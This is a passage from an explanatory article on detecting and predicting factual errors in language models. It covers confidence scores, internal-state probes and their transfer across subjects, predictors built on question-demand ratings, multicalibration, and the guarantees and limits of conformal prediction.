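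Correcting the errors was harder still. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the errors they had flagged when some wording of the question had produced the right answer, and 2–4% when none had. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the errors that no wording could fix. Part of this gap comes from how the errors were labeled, since a method that rephrases the question is unlikely to fix an error that persisted through 30 paraphrases. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases.

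### Why different errors need different signals

A model's stated confidence is useful mainly when the model tends to express doubt. Kim and colleagues asked several models for an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The models typically gave high scores to their wrong answers and scores near zero only when they declined to answer, so the scores added little information to the answers. Detectors that used such verbal signals were the best at flagging questions that the model sometimes answered with "I don't know", but the worst at flagging persistent errors.

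Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes an error only if its answers vary. This can still catch some errors that no rewording corrected, if the wrong answer kept changing.

Internal signals could in principle reveal an error that a model repeats in every run. The model might give the same wrong date each time while its internal numbers still differ from those behind a well-learned fact, as they do in the familiar-name mechanism. In Kim and colleagues' tests, detectors that read the internal state caught persistent errors better than the other uncertainty-based detectors did, but the comparison covered only four internal, three repeated-answer and two verbal methods, with two methods belonging to more than one group. Cheang and colleagues found that errors built on misleading associations look much like ordinary recall inside the model, so a detector may not be able to tell the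 two apart.

### Reading the model before it answers

Internal signals can warn of a wrong answer before the model has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal numbers of six open models just after each had processed a question. For each model, they averaged the numbers separately for trivia questions it went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Their program, a type of tool called a probe, scores a new question by measuring how far the model's state lies along that direction.

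They trained the probe only on trivia and then tried it on other subjects. They compared it with a predictor that used only the text of the question, and with the model's stated confidence. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model:

| Questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
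| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Math word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe transferred well between kinds of facts, which is good evidence that it picks up more than the subject of the question. On word problems it did no better than chance. Before a model starts a calculation, its internal state holds little information about how the calculation will turn out, so a probe that reads the state at that point may be too early. The probe also gave high scores to some wrong factual answers. One of the highest-scoring, from a smaller model, Mistral 7B, put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882.

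How well a probe works on new subjects depends heavily on the questions used to train it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and they scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other tests. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. New probes trained on each of those tests scored between 0.61 and 0.96, so the models contained a usable signal, but in a different direction for each test. Training on several tests at once raised the scores for one model, Qwen2-7B, by about 30 points. General trivia questions are probably better for training because they cover many subjects.

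Other studies found a similar pattern:

- Probes that *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained on one set of math problems worked well on another, but probes didn't transfer stably from logic to math.
- *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked for signs that a question has no answer. Probes transferred between two sets of math problems in all six models, with scores from 0.77 to 0.97. Between math and reading questions, four of the six models failed a standard that the researchers had set in advance. All six failed when the researchers chose where to read the model's state without using any results from the new questions.
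- In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a probe for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 0.76 on the competition problems used to select it and 0.29 on the final test. That test had only 30 problems, so the drop may be largely chance, but so few problems couldn't have established a good score either.

Outside users can't run these probes on a hosted model because the company hosting it doesn't normally reveal the model's internal numbers.

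### Predicting success from the question alone

Another approach predicts errors from the question, without using the model's answer or internal state. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences each requires. Most ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. A further rating covers how hard the answer is to guess. A statistical program then learned, for each of 15 models, which combinations of ratings tend to go with wrong answers.

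One DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, which means it should solve about half of the questions with a demand of 4.5. A typical school math problem has a demand of 2, so the model will probably solve it. A hard olympiad problem has a demand of 4 or 5, so the outcome is much less certain.

The researchers compared their predictor with two that work directly from the question's text. To test transfer, they held back whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks (published collections of test questions), during training. These are average AUROC scores, with more weight on the more accurate models:

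| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A simpler summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three worked well on familiar tasks, and the first held up best on new ones. Someone who tests a predictor only on familiar tasks could therefore easily choose one that is useless on new ones.

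In Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the AUROC of the predictor for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Yet the average gap between predicted and actual success rates on the new benchmarks was only 1.5 percentage points. The predictor could still forecast how often o1 would succeed, but it was much worse at identifying which questions o1 would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and uneven coverage of the different demands. If they are right, the problem may be worse for today's models, for which fewer of the questions are hard.

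The scores cover failures of every kind, including reasoning errors, so they don't show how well the method predicts invented facts in particular.

There is much less evidence on new versions of a model. A probe reads one model's internal numbers, so its developers would have to recheck it, and probably retrain it, for every new snapshot. Zhou and colleagues' question ratings can be reused, but the program that turns them into predictions has to learn from each new model's results.

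A checker built for one version of a model might still work on the next. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) asked five models to judge whether their own and other models' answers were correct, and found that they had no consistent advantage when judging their own. Other models can therefore detect much of what a model can detect by reading an answer. But the paper compared different models, not successive versions of one model, and a new version may have been trained to stop making exactly the errors that the old checker caught.

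### Confidence that is right only on average

A detector's score is easier to use if it is a probability. The detector is calibrated if, for example, when it gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are (*Beyond the Final Layer*, 2025).

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a model is right 80% of the time, a detector that gives every answer a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

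Good calibration overall can also hide a bad subject area. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 80%, with these invented results:

| Subject | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 250 | 155 | 62% |
| Everything else | 750 | 645 | 86% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The total matches the stated confidence exactly, but someone who asks only medical questions will get wrong answers 38% of the time, nearly twice as often as the detector suggests. The same can happen with languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* found that the last stage of a model's processing gives the best-calibrated confidence in English, but a somewhat earlier stage is better for nearly all the other languages tested. A detector set up in English could therefore be overconfident or underconfident in other languages.

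Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires the probabilities to be right within each of several chosen groups. To achieve it, a program finds the combination of group and confidence level where the stated confidence is furthest from the true accuracy, taking into account how many answers are affected. It replaces the stated confidence with the accuracy and repeats until the remaining gaps are small.

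Even this can hide errors within a group, as Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show. They used a detector that was already multicalibrated by topic and looked at answers about computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80%:

| Model's written reasoning | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
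| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All these answers | 76.1% | 74.7% |

About two in five answers were in the first row. The detector was far too confident about those and underconfident about the rest, but the two errors almost cancelled out. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning, the average squared error of the predictions fell by 4.5–15.0% on four tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Calibration by topic stayed about the same.

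The improvement is modest, but the example is relevant to the claim that errors are unpredictable. A user who saw only the answer could not have told the two groups apart, while someone who could read the reasoning might have noticed it going back and forth between options. The method requires access to that reasoning, which some products hide, and enough marked answers in each group to measure that group's accuracy.

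### What conformal prediction guarantees

A company that wants a guarantee instead of a score can use conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

The threshold comes from held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in building the system. Suppose there are 99 of them. The software samples ten answers to each question, groups them by meaning and calculates

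score = 1 − the share of samples that give the right answer

A low score means the model favored the right answer. The software sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the software will return every answer that makes up at least 20% of the samples for a new question. For the sotorasib question with its 6/4 split, the user would get both G12C and G12D. If all ten answers were identical, the user would get only that answer.

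More generally, with n held-out questions and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold and the right answer is in the set. This argument holds even if the model is poor or its confidence is uncalibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

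Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to language models in several ways. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach and colleagues, 2023) keeps sampling answers until the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead removes doubtful claims from a long answer until the chance that everything left is correct reaches a chosen level.

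The guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of common questions, which make up 80% of the total, but for only 70% of the rest. The average is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but someone who asks only the second kind of question will find the right answer missing 30% of the time. A company can fix this for any group of questions it names in advance by using held-out questions from that group to set a separate threshold. For a 90% guarantee, it would need at least nine held-out questions per group, and many more for useful results. But it can't do this for every kind of question, because some kinds are so narrow that they will have no held-out questions. Without further assumptions about how questions are related, no method can guarantee 90% for each one and still return sets small enough to be useful.

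The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out questions. With a particular set of 99, the true success rate will typically be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 held-out questions, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

Persistent errors are a problem here too. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the set contains only that answer and appears as certain as possible. Such cases fall within the permitted 10%, and the method doesn't flag them. A user therefore can't assume that a set with a single answer is right 90% of the time.

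A set made from sampled answers also can't include an answer the model never produces. If the right answer is missing from the samples on 15% of questions, no threshold can get the success rate above 85%. One possible response is to predict which questions have this problem. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) trained classifiers to predict what it calls matchability, which is apparently whether the model's samples include an answer that matches the reference. A classifier trained on one model's results also worked reasonably well for others, with AUROC scores above 0.72 for every pairing of five models. However, the researchers tested the classifiers on the same 2,104 questions they had used for training, and they caution that the result doesn't establish transfer to unseen questions, new subjects or hosted models.

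Finally, the proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones and that the model has not changed. If the model changed without notice, the guarantee would no longer apply, but the software would still return sets labeled "90%".
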